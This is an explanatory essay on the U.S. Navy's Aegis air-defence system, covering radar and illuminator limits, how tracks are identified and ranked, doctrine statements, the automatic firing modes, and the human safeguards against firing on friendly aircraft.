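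| Attacker | Illumination can begin | Attacker arrives | Full slots per illuminator | Slots with four illuminators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-flying missile | 190 seconds | 300 seconds | 11 | 44 |
| Subsonic sea-skimmer | 23 seconds | 86 seconds | 6 | 24 |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer | 14 seconds | 38 seconds | 2 | 8 |

Even these totals are too high, because they assume that all four dishes have a clear line to the raid, and the ship's superstructure may block some of them. If only two can point at it, the totals halve. The launcher also has to fire fast enough to fill the slots. Using 120 slots in 300 seconds would require a launch every 2.5 seconds, and the first four slots in each row need four interceptors to arrive together.

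Two missiles fired at the same target can share an illuminator because both home on the same reflection, but a follow-up pair needs another slot. If each attacker has a 9 percent chance of surviving, as in Calfee and Rowe's simulation, 44 slots would be enough to stop about 40 attackers.

The ship may run out of missiles first. It would need 88 missiles to fill 44 slots, and 240 to fill 120, if it fired them in pairs. A Ticonderoga-class cruiser has 122 launch cells and the later Arleigh Burke destroyers have 96, but some of those cells hold weapons for attacking land targets or submarines.

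### Weather, clutter, jamming and gaps

The radar's low-altitude performance is hard to predict because the radar horizon changes with the weather. *Radar Development for Air and Missile Defense* compares 20 cases in which SPY-1 radars faced very similar low-flying test targets, and the range at which the radar established a firm track varied by more than a factor of two. Where the testers had measured the atmosphere, APL's computer model reproduced the ranges closely, so atmospheric conditions seem to explain most of the variation. The 86 seconds of warning against the slower sea-skimmer could therefore be much longer or shorter on a particular day.

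Layers of air with different temperature and humidity sometimes form a duct that traps radar waves near the surface and carries them past the horizon. The radar can then detect a low-flying missile earlier, but it also picks up more clutter. Naval Sea Systems Command's *Sensors* includes a radar picture from the cruiser USS *Lake Erie* in the Persian Gulf, with echoes outlining the Gulf's whole shore and extending into Iraq. The article warns that such echoes can hide real targets and overload an automatic radar with false tracks. Clutter can affect the missile too. An APL passage quoted by CIMSEC, a maritime security website, lists mid-course guidance errors and changes in the illuminator's power on the target among the possible effects of the environment.

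The Navy met this problem early, when *Ticonderoga* was off Lebanon and its radar produced many false alarms from insect swarms and mountains. Engineers rewrote about a tenth of the software so that operators could adjust the radar's sensitivity and mark threat and non-threat sectors. A later version, SPY-1D(V), added many waveforms for canceling clutter.

Land tests of the SPY-1D(V) radar missed many faults. Naval Sea Systems Command reports that engineers found some of them during more than 34 hours of testing aboard the destroyer USS *Pinckney*, and found more on later trips. After USS *Halsey* completed the operational test, testers judged the radar "operationally effective", for the first time in the history of Aegis, according to the same account. Earlier versions had by then been at sea for about two decades. This history is a reason not to treat an early demonstration as proof of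 performance near land, though it doesn't mean the earlier versions were useless.

Jamming has an advantage over the radar at long range because a jammer's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square of distance, while the radar's echo weakens with the fourth power. As the jamming aircraft comes closer, its echo becomes strong enough to detect. SPY-1 can also change frequency to avoid some jamming. Frank and O'Haver add that the redesigned antenna of SPY-1B and SPY-1D picks up much less from outside the main beam, which makes it harder to jam from the side.

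When all four faces work, the radar covers the whole horizon. If one fails, a quarter of the horizon loses its main radar coverage. The radar also won't create tracks automatically in a sector where the crew has blocked automatic detection, and land can hide a target completely. Reduced radar coverage was one of the problems aboard the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* when it shot down an American fighter in 2024.

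### SPY-6 and missiles with their own radar

SPY-1 is a passive array, so its transmitters feed power through waveguides to the phase shifters. Much of that power is lost on the way out, and part of the returning signal is lost too. An active array avoids most of this loss with a small amplifier at every element. Engineers have known the advantages for decades, but cost was a serious obstacle. In 1993 Frank and O'Haver reported projected prices of $500 to $1,000 per module, or $2.5 million to $5 million for a face with 5,000 elements.

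The Navy's new SPY-6 is an active array. Naval Sea Systems Command says it uses gallium nitride, an efficient semiconductor, and is built from two-foot cubes. Its receivers also digitize the signals before combining them, so the computer can combine the same signals in several ways to form several receiving beams after one transmission. This saves radar time, although the transmitted energy has to cover all those directions.

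| Version | Main ships | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SPY-1A | First 12 cruisers | Original production radar |
| SPY-1B | Later cruisers | Better resistance to jamming; smaller electronics |
| SPY-1D | Arleigh Burke destroyers from 1991 | All four faces on one deckhouse |
| SPY-1D(V) | Destroyers from *Pinckney* (DDG-91) | Better performance in clutter near land |
| SPY-1F | Norwegian frigates | Smaller faces and about half the range |
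| SPY-6(V)1 | Flight III Arleigh Burke destroyers | Active array with 37 blocks per face |
| SPY-6(V)4 | Planned for Flight IIA Arleigh Burke destroyers | Active array with 24 blocks per face |

A published estimate makes SPY-6(V)1 about 32 times as sensitive as SPY-1. By the fourth-power rule, SPY-6(V)1 could detect the same object about 2.4 times as far away. It still can't detect a sea-skimmer below the horizon, but it should need less time to find a small missile once the missile appears.

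Johns Hopkins APL (2021) reported the delivery of the first SPY-6 array for *Jack H. Lucas* (DDG-125), the first Flight III destroyer, which the Navy commissioned in 2023. In 2020 the U.S. Naval Institute described plans to fit SPY-6 to the older Flight IIA destroyers, DDG-79 through DDG-124 and DDG-127. That work will take years, so in 2026 most Aegis ships still have SPY-1, and SPY-6 is mainly on the newest destroyers.

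Active-homing missiles are spreading independently of the new radar. SM-6 and the newest versions of SM-2 and ESSM carry their own transmitters and fit the launch cells that Aegis ships already have, so ships with SPY-1 can use them if their software supports the missile. Against the supersonic sea-skimmer, these missiles would remove the limit of eight illuminator slots. The main constraints would then be launch rate, missile stock and the 38 seconds of warning. On a long flight, the missile still depends on updates from the ship until its own small radar can find the target.

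## How do the computers turn a radar track into an engagement?

Once the radar has a firm track, the crew has to decide what the object is, how urgent it is and which weapon can reach it. Two programs do most of the processing for those decisions. The command-and-decision element identifies the track and ranks it against the others, and the weapon control system plans the shot. Identifying the track is much harder than planning the shot, which is mostly geometry, and every later step depends on the identification.

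### The nine elements

*Fire Control Systems*, from an older Navy gunner's manual, divides the Aegis weapon system into nine elements. All except the launcher and the missile have their own computer programs. Operators control three of the programs with doctrine statements.

| Element | Work | Under doctrine statements? |
|---|---|---|
| SPY-1 radar | Searches, tracks and sends corrections to missiles | Yes |
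| Command-and-decision element | Coordinates engagements, IFF queries, data links and electronic warfare | Yes |
| Weapon control system | Schedules, controls and assesses engagements | Yes |
| Fire control system | Points the illuminators | No |
| Launcher | Stores and fires the missiles | No |
| Standard Missile | Intercepts the target | No |
| Aegis Display System | Shows tracks, coastlines and weapon zones | No |
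| Operational Readiness Test System | Finds faults and switches to backup equipment | No |
| Aegis Combat Training System | Runs exercises on board and records them for review | No |

The weapon control system controls the illuminators and the launcher, so a doctrine statement can still affect them indirectly. The readiness test system measures voltages and power and displays the most serious effect of any fault it finds. It can detect a broken circuit but not a wrong track identity in a computer that is working properly.

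Guns, sonar, helicopters and jamming equipment are outside the nine elements. According to *AN/SPY-1 Radar System*, from the same manual, they belong to the wider Aegis combat system, which connects them to the core.

### From track to intercept

A track records an object's motion, identity, broad class (such as aircraft, cruise missile or debris) and exact type, according to *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020). The radar measures the motion. Much of the rest comes from IFF replies, data links and intercepted radar signals, and the computers have to match each report to the right track.

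Matching reports to tracks is easy when the reports give precise positions and the objects are far apart. An intercepted signal is harder to place because it gives the direction of a transmitter but not its distance. If the direction could be wrong by 3 degrees, the error at 100 km is about 5 km to either side, so two aircraft 4 km apart could both fit. If one is an attacker using its radar and the other is a friendly fighter, the computers could attach the attacker's signal to the fighter. Data links can cause similar errors, since reports from other ships may arrive late or with a constant error in position.

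The command-and-decision element then compares the evidence with identification doctrine. These rules account for the likely enemy and the area, and specify what further evidence would settle the identity. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an APL article about sharing radar data between ships, describes rules that use speed, position relative to borders and airways, and IFF codes. A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, also lists intelligence, operational orders and how an aircraft responds to an order to maneuver.

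Public accounts of Aegis say little about how it ranks threats. One common measure in air defense is the time until an object comes closest to the ship. For an object on a straight course at constant speed,

time to closest approach = distance left to the nearest point on its course ÷ speed

Suppose a missile 36 km away is flying straight at the ship at 300 meters per second, so it will arrive in 120 seconds. An airliner 25 km away is flying at 240 meters per second on a course that passes 7 km from the ship. It is 24 km from its nearest point to the ship (because 24² + 7² = 25²) and will get there in 100 seconds. By time alone, the airliner would rank above the missile. The 7 km distance at that point is a reason to rank it lower, but it stays off the target list altogether because of its identity.

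*Knowledge based automatic threat evaluation and weapon assignment*, a patent for a general air-defense system rather than Aegis, describes a program that scores each hostile object by the danger it poses to defended areas. If the score passes a threshold, the program calculates trial intercepts and recommends weapons in order of time to intercept, shortest first.

In a trial intercept for the missile in the example, the ship fires after 10 seconds, when the missile is 33 km away. An interceptor flying at 680 meters per second closes the gap at 980 meters per second, so they meet about 34 seconds later, roughly 23 km from the ship. The weapon control system then has to reserve an illuminator for the last 10 seconds of that flight and avoid assigning it to another interceptor at the same time. It revises the schedule as new targets appear.

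Small errors in estimated speed matter over a flight that long. If the estimate of the missile's speed is off by 10 meters per second, its predicted position will be off by 340 meters after 34 seconds. Bath explains that most combat systems therefore process the same radar measurements in more than one way. For long predictions, the computer gives each new measurement little weight, which produces a steady estimate that reacts slowly when the target turns. To point an illuminator, it gives new measurements more weight, so the estimate reacts faster but is less steady.

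Before launch, the combat system gives the missile a common time and coordinate system, so later corrections refer to the same point in space. After the intercept, the weapon control system assesses the result. If the attacker survives and the ship needs another 10 seconds to check and fire again, the second interceptor meets it about 14 km from the ship and a third about 7.5 km from the ship.

Bath gives a formula for the chance of stopping a whole raid:

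P = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]ᵐ

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, n is the number of attempts the ship can make against each attacker, and m is the number of attackers. If each attempt has a 70 percent chance of success, as in Calfee and Rowe's simulation, a ship facing five attackers stops all of them 17 percent of the time with one attempt at each, 62 percent with two and 87 percent with three.

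The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. To make them more nearly so, Bath recommends a different technology for each layer of defense, such as a long-range missile followed by a shorter-range missile and jamming. An attacker that can defeat one is then less likely to defeat the next. But different weapons don't help if they all rely on the same wrong identification. The next table shows how such an error carries through the sequence.

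| Step | What it passes on | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matching reports | One track with the evidence attached | Evidence about one aircraft ends up on another |
| Identification | A label, on this ship and over the data links | A friendly aircraft becomes a target, or a missile passes as friendly |
| Ranking | An order of urgency | The friendly aircraft takes a place ahead of a real attacker |
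| Weapon choice | A weapon for each target | The ship commits missiles it needs elsewhere |
| Scheduling | A launch time and an illuminator slot | A real attacker has to wait for the illuminator |
| Assessment | Hit, miss or uncertain | A hit on a friendly aircraft counts as a success |

The steps after identification would not by themselves reveal that a track had been misidentified. An interceptor uses the track's position and speed, so it can hit a friendly aircraft as accurately as an enemy one. To prevent this, a person has to notice the mistake, or new evidence has to change the track's identification, before the missile arrives.

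### Why identity is the weakest input

The radar measures a target's position repeatedly, and each measurement shows how far off the last prediction was. Identity can't be measured this way, so the crew and computers infer it from codes, behavior and other people's reports, all of which can mislead. Faults in a ship's own IFF equipment, like those on USS *Gettysburg*, can hide a friendly aircraft's identity just as a broken transponder on the aircraft can.

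*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) shows how to combine such evidence mathematically. It uses five labels from a system then under development for Aegis: hostile, unknown-assume enemy, unknown evaluated, unknown-assume friend, and friend. In general, only "hostile" leads directly to an engagement.

His example has four sources: IFF, visual observation, a data network, and a sensor that recognizes aircraft types without their cooperation. He invented the accuracy figures rather than taking them from real equipment, but they show how much very little evidence can shift an identification. A friendly aircraft fails to answer IFF 40 percent of the time and a hostile one 90 percent of the time, so a failure to answer multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile rather than friendly by 2.25 (0.9 ÷ 0.4). The data network has no identity for 25 percent of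 friends and 75 percent of hostiles, so a missing identity multiplies the odds by another 3. If the recognition sensor can't identify the aircraft either, the odds are multiplied by a further 1.09. An inconclusive visual sighting doesn't change them.

Together these make a factor of about 7.4, although no source has identified the aircraft as hostile. What that means depends on who is flying in the area:

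| Share of aircraft that are friendly beforehand | Chance that this aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|
| 99 percent | 7 percent |
| 90 percent | 45 percent |
| 50 percent | 88 percent |

A silent aircraft could therefore be almost certainly harmless on a quiet day but a probable attacker during a war. A crew that overestimates how many enemies are in the air can read the sensors correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

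The calculation also assumes that the sources fail independently. Ralston notes that information on a data network may come from earlier IFF attempts or sightings. If the network has no identity for the aircraft only because the aircraft's transponder is broken, the missing identity adds no evidence beyond the missing IFF reply. Without the extra factor of 3, the 45 percent in the table falls to 21 percent.

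Verbal rules also lead to errors. Ralston gives the example of a rule that allows an engagement if visual observation or the recognition sensor indicates "hostile" and neither IFF nor the network indicates "friend". With his invented figures, that rule would label 56 percent of hostile aircraft and 1.7 percent of friendly ones as hostile. Requiring stronger evidence would protect more friends but let more attackers through. Ralston's method chooses a rule by assigning a penalty to each kind of error, and commanders have to set those penalties.

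Bath wrote in 2020 that combat systems did little to combine background knowledge and intelligence numerically with their own sensor data. Estimates of what share of tracks were likely to be hostile probably affected the engagement decision mainly through doctrine rules and the crew's judgment, which makes those estimates hard to check afterwards.

Sharing tracks can spread an error further. *Single Integrated Air Picture* measures, which Bath reproduces, separate the accuracy of an identity from its commonality, or whether every ship holds the same one. A group of ships that all label a friendly fighter as hostile would score well on commonality. Agreement between ships is therefore weak evidence that an identity is correct if they all got it from the same source. *History of BGAAWC* (2002), an account of an APL program to coordinate air defense across a battle group, reports data-link faults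 and many cases of friendly forces engaging each other in fleet exercises.

### From Navy computers to shared software

The first Aegis cruisers used computers built for the military, which ran programs written in CMS-2, a Navy programming language. According to the U.S. Navy, the cruiser *Chosin* was the first ship with the UYK-43, a military computer with more processing capacity. The destroyer *Michael Murphy*, commissioned in 2012 with a version of Baseline 7, used commercially developed processors and displays. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat*, a 2021 interview, Lockheed Martin director Rich Calabrese said that the software had also come to include commercial languages such as C++ and Java.

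Calabrese explained that before Baseline 9, crews switched between separate programs for air defense and ballistic missile defense. Grant and Montoya (2020) say in *Air and Missile Defense* that Baseline 9 combined the two missions in one system. A planning program helps the crew divide the radar's time and energy between them.

Baseline 10 supports the SPY-6 radar. The combat system gives this radar an objective, and the radar determines how to meet it. Another program coordinates the ship's sensors. If a smaller radar can track an object well enough, the main radar is free for other tasks. Baseline 9 is not obsolete, because ships with the older radar still need new versions of their software.

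Engineers now build both baselines from the Common Source Library, a collection of code also used on littoral combat ships and Coast Guard cutters. They switch functions on or off to suit each ship's equipment. A littoral combat ship, for example, uses the command-and-decision and display programs but doesn't need the full weapon control system. Engineers can write a correction once for many ships, though a mistake in a shared function can also reach many of them.

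The ship's computers still have to run the new software. Upgrading an older ship used to mean removing whole racks of equipment. Calabrese described how to avoid some of this work by using modern computers that imitate the older ones and run the same Aegis programs in much less space. Connecting the modern computers to old equipment elsewhere on the ship remains difficult.

The next stage is the Integrated Combat System, a common software suite for the Navy's surface ships. Biehn (2021), in *AEGIS Baseline 10 and SPY-6 Integration & Path to Navy Operational Architecture*, names the Common Source Library as its foundation. Rear Admiral Fred Pyle said in *How the US Navy is creating the ‘nirvana of one combat system’* (Eckstein, 2023) that it would let a group of ships operate as a single system, with software comparing their positions and missile stocks to find the best response. The system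 was still a concept at that time.

Lockheed Martin (2026) announced the first delivery under the scheme, Baseline 9.C3.0, on May 28, 2026. It is a new version of Baseline 9, not a complete replacement for Aegis. Engineers compiled it in Forge, a new development environment, and rebuilt the display software. The release also prepares for software in containers, which package a program with the files it needs so that engineers can replace one part without rebuilding the rest.

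The company says the delivery begins a six-month cycle of updates and certifications. Taylor (2026), in *Integrated Combat System baseline delivered to U.S. Navy by Lockheed Martin*, attributes the same claims to the company and adds no independent test results. The second delivery would be due around the end of November 2026 on that schedule, so it is too early to say whether the cycle works. Delivery to the Navy doesn't mean every ship has the software.

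Six months would still be a large change from the several years that each of the large baselines Calabrese described took. Young (1992), in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, put the time from first design to deployment at ten to twelve years, but that figure is less comparable because it covers a whole new combat system. Faster updates could bring corrections to ships sooner, but crews would have to relearn parts of the system more often. Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, warns that frequent software changes already make it harder to keep skills current.

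### AI and decision aids

Automation in Aegis is much older than today's machine learning. A program can apply doctrine statements, schedule illuminators or match weapons to targets by ordinary calculation, without learning from data.

Watermolen makes the clearest official claim about newer AI, writing that AI and machine learning now speed up radar processing and help separate threats such as small drones from background noise. The article doesn't name the software or the ships that carry it, and it gives no test results. It is evidence that the Navy says it uses machine learning for this, but not of how well the method works. Lockheed Martin's announcement of Baseline 9.C3.0 doesn't mention AI. Since much of Aegis is secret, the Navy may use more AI than it has described.

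Decision aids are better documented, although the details again come mainly from the manufacturer. Calabrese said newer algorithms recommend weapons for particular targets and can show the operator probabilities or the reasons for a choice. He also said operators would increasingly have to rely on automation, because some engagements leave no time for a person to approve each step. In those cases, the operator would watch and intervene only to stop an action.

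A displayed probability could help the operator do that, but, like Ralston's calculation, it requires engineers to know how often each sensor is wrong. Ralston expects those error rates to vary with the forces, their training and where they are fighting. A figure supported by exercises in the open ocean could be badly wrong near a busy coast.

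## What do doctrine statements and the firing modes do?

A doctrine statement pairs a set of conditions with an action, and the computers carry out the action on every track that meets all the conditions. On an Aegis ship, "doctrine" also refers to these rules, which are closer to lines of a computer program than to the general guidance on how to fight that the word usually means elsewhere in the military. The Navy's specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes people entering doctrine by hand to select and adjust the system's automated reactions.

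A doctrine statement can trigger actions other than firing. An identification statement changes a track's label, such as from unknown to assumed enemy. A track-management statement changes how the computers handle a track or an area of sky, for example by sending an IFF query or by blocking automatic detection near a mountainous coast. An engagement statement prepares an attack or carries it out. These names are informal, since *Fire Control Systems* groups the statements only by the program they control.

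An identification statement can matter as much as an engagement statement, because the engagement statement may use its result as a condition. If one statement labels every fast, low, silent track as an assumed enemy, and another makes the system fire on assumed enemies that come close, the two together can lead from first detection to launch, even if nobody on the ship ever decided to fire on everything fast, low and silent.

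### One statement and three tracks

The values in real doctrine statements are secret, so the engagement statement below is invented. It uses the same kinds of evidence as identification and threat ranking.

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Identity | Hostile, or unknown and assumed enemy |
| IFF | No valid friendly or civil reply |
| Speed | Above 200 meters per second (about 390 knots) |
| Height | Below 300 meters |
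| Range | Within 30 km |
| Closest approach | Present course passes within 2 km of the ship |
| **Action** | **Engage with two SM-2 missiles** |

Suppose the ship also has an identification statement that labels a track as an assumed enemy if it is fast, low, heading roughly for the ship and silent on IFF. Three objects are now 25 km away. The first is a sea-skimming missile. The second is an airliner climbing out of a nearby airport and answering IFF with a civil code. The third is a friendly jet flying low back to the carrier, and the ship is no longer receiving its IFF reply.

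| Property | Missile | Airliner | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Assumed enemy: meets | Assumed friend: fails | Assumed enemy: meets |
| IFF | No reply: meets | Civil reply: fails | No reply: meets |
| Speed | 300 m/s: meets | 180 m/s: fails | 250 m/s: meets |
| Height | 5 m: meets | 2,500 m: fails | 200 m: meets |
| Range | 25 km: meets | 25 km: meets | 25 km: meets |
| Closest approach | 0 km: meets | 1 km: meets | 1 km: meets |
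| **Qualifies?** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

If a sailor mistakenly labeled the airliner hostile, its IFF reply, speed and height would each still disqualify it.

The radar has measured the friendly jet correctly and the computers have applied the rule exactly as written, but the jet still meets all six conditions. The identity and IFF conditions both depend on the same missing reply, so they amount to a single check. The other four establish only that something fast and low is coming towards the ship, which is true of the jet.

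The crew could protect the jet by lowering the height limit to 100 meters, but then the statement would also exclude a missile cruising at 150 meters. They could instead limit the statement to tracks that a person has labeled hostile, which would be safer but slower. A missile diving from high altitude would meet either height limit only just before impact, so the ship would need another statement for it.

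Small changes in a track can also determine whether it qualifies. An aircraft 25 km away that would pass 5 km from the ship is flying about 11.5 degrees off a direct course. A 7-degree turn towards the ship would bring its predicted path within 2 km of the ship. Pilots often make such turns for reasons unrelated to the ship.

The conditions limit what the computers do by themselves, but not necessarily the crew, who can still attack a track by hand if they believe it is a threat. In 1988, for example, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired on an airliner that was answering IFF.

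### The four settings

What happens to the missile and the jet depends on how much the engagement statement allows the computers to do. Scharre describes four settings in *Army of None* (2018). He had earlier led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. For the book, he visited the Navy's Aegis training center, where Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer USS *Ramage*, explained the system and had sailors demonstrate it.

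In Manual, people carry out the engagement directly. The other settings each need an active doctrine statement. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution (the calculations needed to hit the target), and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the engagement, but a person still has to take a positive action before the missile launches. Scharre doesn't list the extra automated steps, so it is hard to tell how much work Auto SM saves. The name is also misleading, because it is easy to confuse with a setting that fires without waiting for a person. In Auto-Special, the computer fires at any track that meets the statement's conditions unless a person intervenes.

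People who study weapons often describe this difference as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes the two by what happens if the person does nothing. The engagement stops if the human is in the loop and continues if the human is on the loop. By that definition, Auto-Special is the only one of the four settings with a human on the loop.

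| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do to fire | If nobody acts | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target and supports the crew's calculations | Carry out each step and fire | No launch | Don't fire |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the firing solution | Complete the solution and fire | No launch | Withhold the order |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Take a positive action to release the missile | No launch | Withhold the action |
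| Auto-Special | Selects qualifying tracks, prepares the shot and fires | Nothing, once the statement is active and the weapons are live | Launch | Intervene before launch, or destroy the missile in flight |

Applied to the three tracks, the settings have these results:

| Setting | Missile | Airliner | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The ship fires only if the crew does | The ship fires only if the crew does | The ship fires only if the crew does |
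| Semi-Auto | The computer prepares part of the shot and waits | The statement doesn't apply | The computer prepares part of the shot and waits |
| Auto SM | The computer prepares more of the shot and waits | The statement doesn't apply | The computer prepares more of the shot and waits |
| Auto-Special | The ship fires unless someone stops it | The statement doesn't apply | The ship fires unless someone stops it |

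The computer treats the missile and the jet identically in every row. Semi-Auto and Auto SM give a person the chance to tell them apart, but this helps only if the person has time and some evidence that the computer lacks, such as a radio call from the pilot or a warning from the carrier that one of its jets has a broken transponder.

The settings also determine which mistake results when an officer fails to act in time. Suppose this happens on one qualifying track in five, and the officer otherwise always decides correctly. If nine missiles and one friendly jet qualify during a raid, a setting that waits for the officer fails to engage an average of 1.8 missiles and never fires on the jet. Auto-Special engages all nine missiles but has a one-in-five chance of firing on the jet. If one missile and nine friendly jets qualify instead, Auto-Special would fire on an average of 1.8 jets. It would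 also always engage the missile, while the setting that waits would have a one-in-five chance of failing to do so.

Real officers also make wrong decisions when they do act. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) argues that people in this position often have only a veto and are unwilling to use it against a computer they consider quicker and better informed. If Singer is right, Semi-Auto protects the friendly jet less than the table suggests, because a half-finished firing solution on the screen may look like evidence that the track is dangerous. Scharre is more confident in the Aegis crews, and he thinks more automation might have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*. Both writers can be right about different crews, so you can't tell from the setting alone how much human judgment went into a shot.

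The Ship Self-Defense System, a combat system on other Navy ships, similarly either recommends an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, acts by itself. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a page from a Navy training manual, that action can be firing a weapon, jamming, launching chaff or a decoy, or some combination of these. Launching chaff at the wrong moment is a much smaller mistake than launching a missile, which is a reason to consider the action as well as the degree of automation.

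ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on military AI, lists Aegis among older systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions, which is accurate for Auto-Special. The report also argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. This is only partly true of Aegis, because a crew can rewrite its doctrine statements or choose a different setting on the way to a new region. However, the crew can't make the radar recognize a friendly jet or repair the jet's transponder.

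### Different settings for different threats

A ship can use different modes for different airborne threats. Scharre gives the example of Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which may leave less warning. The crew can activate statements one at a time, in packages or, with the right preparation, all at once with a single button.

This offers a way to protect the friendly jet without giving up automatic fire. The crew could split the invented statement by height:

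| Height of the track | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 meters | Auto-Special | The ship fires on the sea-skimming missile unless someone stops it |
| 100 to 300 meters | Auto SM | The computer prepares a shot at the friendly jet and waits for a person |

The computer still considers both the missile at 5 meters and the jet at 200 meters assumed enemies, but it now treats them differently. A missile that cruises at 150 meters and then descends would start under Auto SM and move to Auto-Special as it crossed the limit.

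The limit has to allow for errors in the radar's measurements. With the precision assumed in the earlier guidance example, a height measured at 25 km could be wrong by about 22 meters, and reflections from the sea make low heights even harder to measure. A limit of 20 meters would therefore separate missiles from aircraft poorly, while a limit of 100 meters leaves a reasonable gap on both sides.

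A pilot who descends below 100 meters loses the protection. Statements written for "aircraft" and "cruise missiles" instead of heights have the same weakness, because the computers have to classify each track. If they classify a jet as a cruise missile, it gets Auto-Special treatment, however carefully the crew wrote the statement for aircraft.

Statements can also overlap. A track at 50 meters might match one statement that waits for a person and another that fires automatically. Galluch told Scharre that his crew tested how their statements overlapped and what the combined effects would be. Such tests make sense because two statements that each look harmless can together produce an unwelcome result, as with the identification and engagement statements.

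### The key

The Fire Inhibit Switch (FIS) is a mechanical safeguard between the computers and the missiles. Scharre explains that when someone inserts a key, a red light comes on, and turning the key to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. Unless the light is green, no firing voltage can reach any of the ship's weapons, whatever commands the computers send.

A crew can test an Auto-Special statement on a ship full of real missiles by leaving the switch on red, activating the statement and seeing whether the computer tries to fire at anything it shouldn't. A software error can't bypass the switch, because the switch cuts the voltage instead of sending the program another instruction.

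Whether Auto-Special takes the human out of the loop also depends on the key. With an Auto-Special statement active and the switch on red, the ship does not fire if nobody acts, so it passes the test for a human in the loop. With the key turned to green, the ship will fire on qualifying tracks unless a person intervenes.

However, the key is a crude way to stop one bad shot. In the example with the three tracks, turning it to red before the ship fired would save the friendly jet, but it would also prevent the ship from firing at the sea-skimming missile. The key only prevents launches, so it can't stop a missile already in the air.

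### The shots Scharre watched

At the training center, Galluch played the ship's commanding officer and put qualified Aegis sailors at the same kinds of terminals they would use at sea. The Navy didn't let Scharre record the exact words of their orders but allowed him to report what he saw.

The sailors began in Manual. They put a simulated track on the screen, and Galluch ordered them to target it. Three of them worked on the firing solution, reporting each step as they finished it. When the solution was ready, Galluch ordered the tactical action officer to turn the key to green, and then gave the order to fire. A sailor pressed the button. Scharre timed the whole process at well under a minute. The tactical action officer turned the key back to red right after the launch.

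For the next shot, they activated Semi-Auto. The computer produced part of the firing solution, and the time to fire fell by more than half. They repeated the exercise in Auto SM, but Scharre doesn't give the time for that mode.

In Auto-Special, the key was still on red when the simulated track appeared. Galluch ordered the tactical action officer to turn it to green, and Scharre counted "only a handful of heartbeats" before a sailor announced that the missiles had launched. The officer again turned the key back to red immediately. Scharre had expected the crew to sit back and watch, but he realized that they deliberately didn't trust the automation enough to do that.

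These rough times are enough to estimate what each setting gains against the sea-skimming missiles in the earlier examples. The next table assumes 40 seconds to fire in Manual, 18 in Semi-Auto and 5 in Auto-Special, measured from first detection at 25.7 km. The interceptor again flies at 680 meters per second, and the ship needs 10 seconds after each miss to check the result and fire again. The table counts only intercepts at least 2 km from the ship.

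| Setting | Subsonic missile: first intercept | Attempts | Supersonic missile: first intercept | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 9.5 km | 2 | None, because it arrives after 38 seconds | 0 |
| Semi-Auto | 14 km | 3 | 6.7 km | 1 |
| Auto-Special | 17 km | 3 | 11 km | 2 |

Against the slower missile, Semi-Auto provides as many attempts as Auto-Special, and a person still decides whether to fire. Against the faster one, Auto-Special allows a second attempt. If the ship fires interceptors in pairs, as in Calfee and Rowe's simulation, that second attempt cuts the chance of a hit on the ship from 9 percent to under 1 percent. The figure of zero attempts for Manual depends heavily on the assumption that the crew takes 40 seconds to fire. A crew that took 30 seconds would get one attempt, about 2.7 km from the ship.

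The table covers a single attacker. When several arrive together and an officer must approve each shot, every approval delays the shots after it. If each approval takes four seconds, the tenth shot leaves 36 seconds after the first, which is nearly as long as the supersonic missile's entire flight from the horizon. Auto-Special avoids this delay, although the launcher, the radar and the illuminators still limit the rate of fire.

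The demonstration probably made every setting look faster than it would be in combat. The sailors knew that a target was about to appear and that their commander wanted them to shoot it. They didn't have to work out whether it was a missile, a friendly jet or an airliner. On a real watch, identification could take longer than all the steps Scharre timed. That would delay the launch in Manual and Semi-Auto, but in Auto-Special the launch might go ahead before the crew had finished identifying the track.

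### Aborting a missile in flight

Galluch then ordered one more shot in Auto-Special. The crew turned the key to green and let the computer fire. After the missile launched, he told them to abort it. A sailor pushed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile disappeared from the radar screen, destroyed in flight.

The abort could save the friendly jet in the example, and unlike the key, it wouldn't stop the ship from engaging the real missile. But if the computer fires 5 seconds after the jet qualifies, the interceptor reaches the jet about 25 seconds later. If the abort takes 5 seconds to work, that leaves about 20 seconds for somebody to notice the mistake, persuade the right person and push the button. A cautious officer in Calfee and Rowe's simulation could spend longer than that on a single decision. A jet closer to the ship would leave less time.

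Scharre saw this demonstration as proof that the crew could take back control after an automatic launch. It shows that the simulated system had an abort function and that the crew knew how to use it. But Galluch had told them when to abort, so they didn't have to do the difficult part, noticing that something was wrong.

### Singer's list

Singer, who wrote *Wired for War*, a book about military robots, published his own list of four modes nine years before Scharre. His article cites no source for the list, which differs from Scharre's in substance as well as wording.

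| Singer's mode | His description | Nearest setting in Scharre's account |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-Automatic | People work with the system to judge when and at what to shoot | Semi-Auto, perhaps also Auto SM |
| Automatic Special | People set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out | Auto-Special in name, but the description is closer to doctrine statements in general |
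| Automatic | Operators receive the data, but the system works without them | Auto-Special |
| Casualty | The system does whatever it calculates is best to keep the ship from being hit | None |

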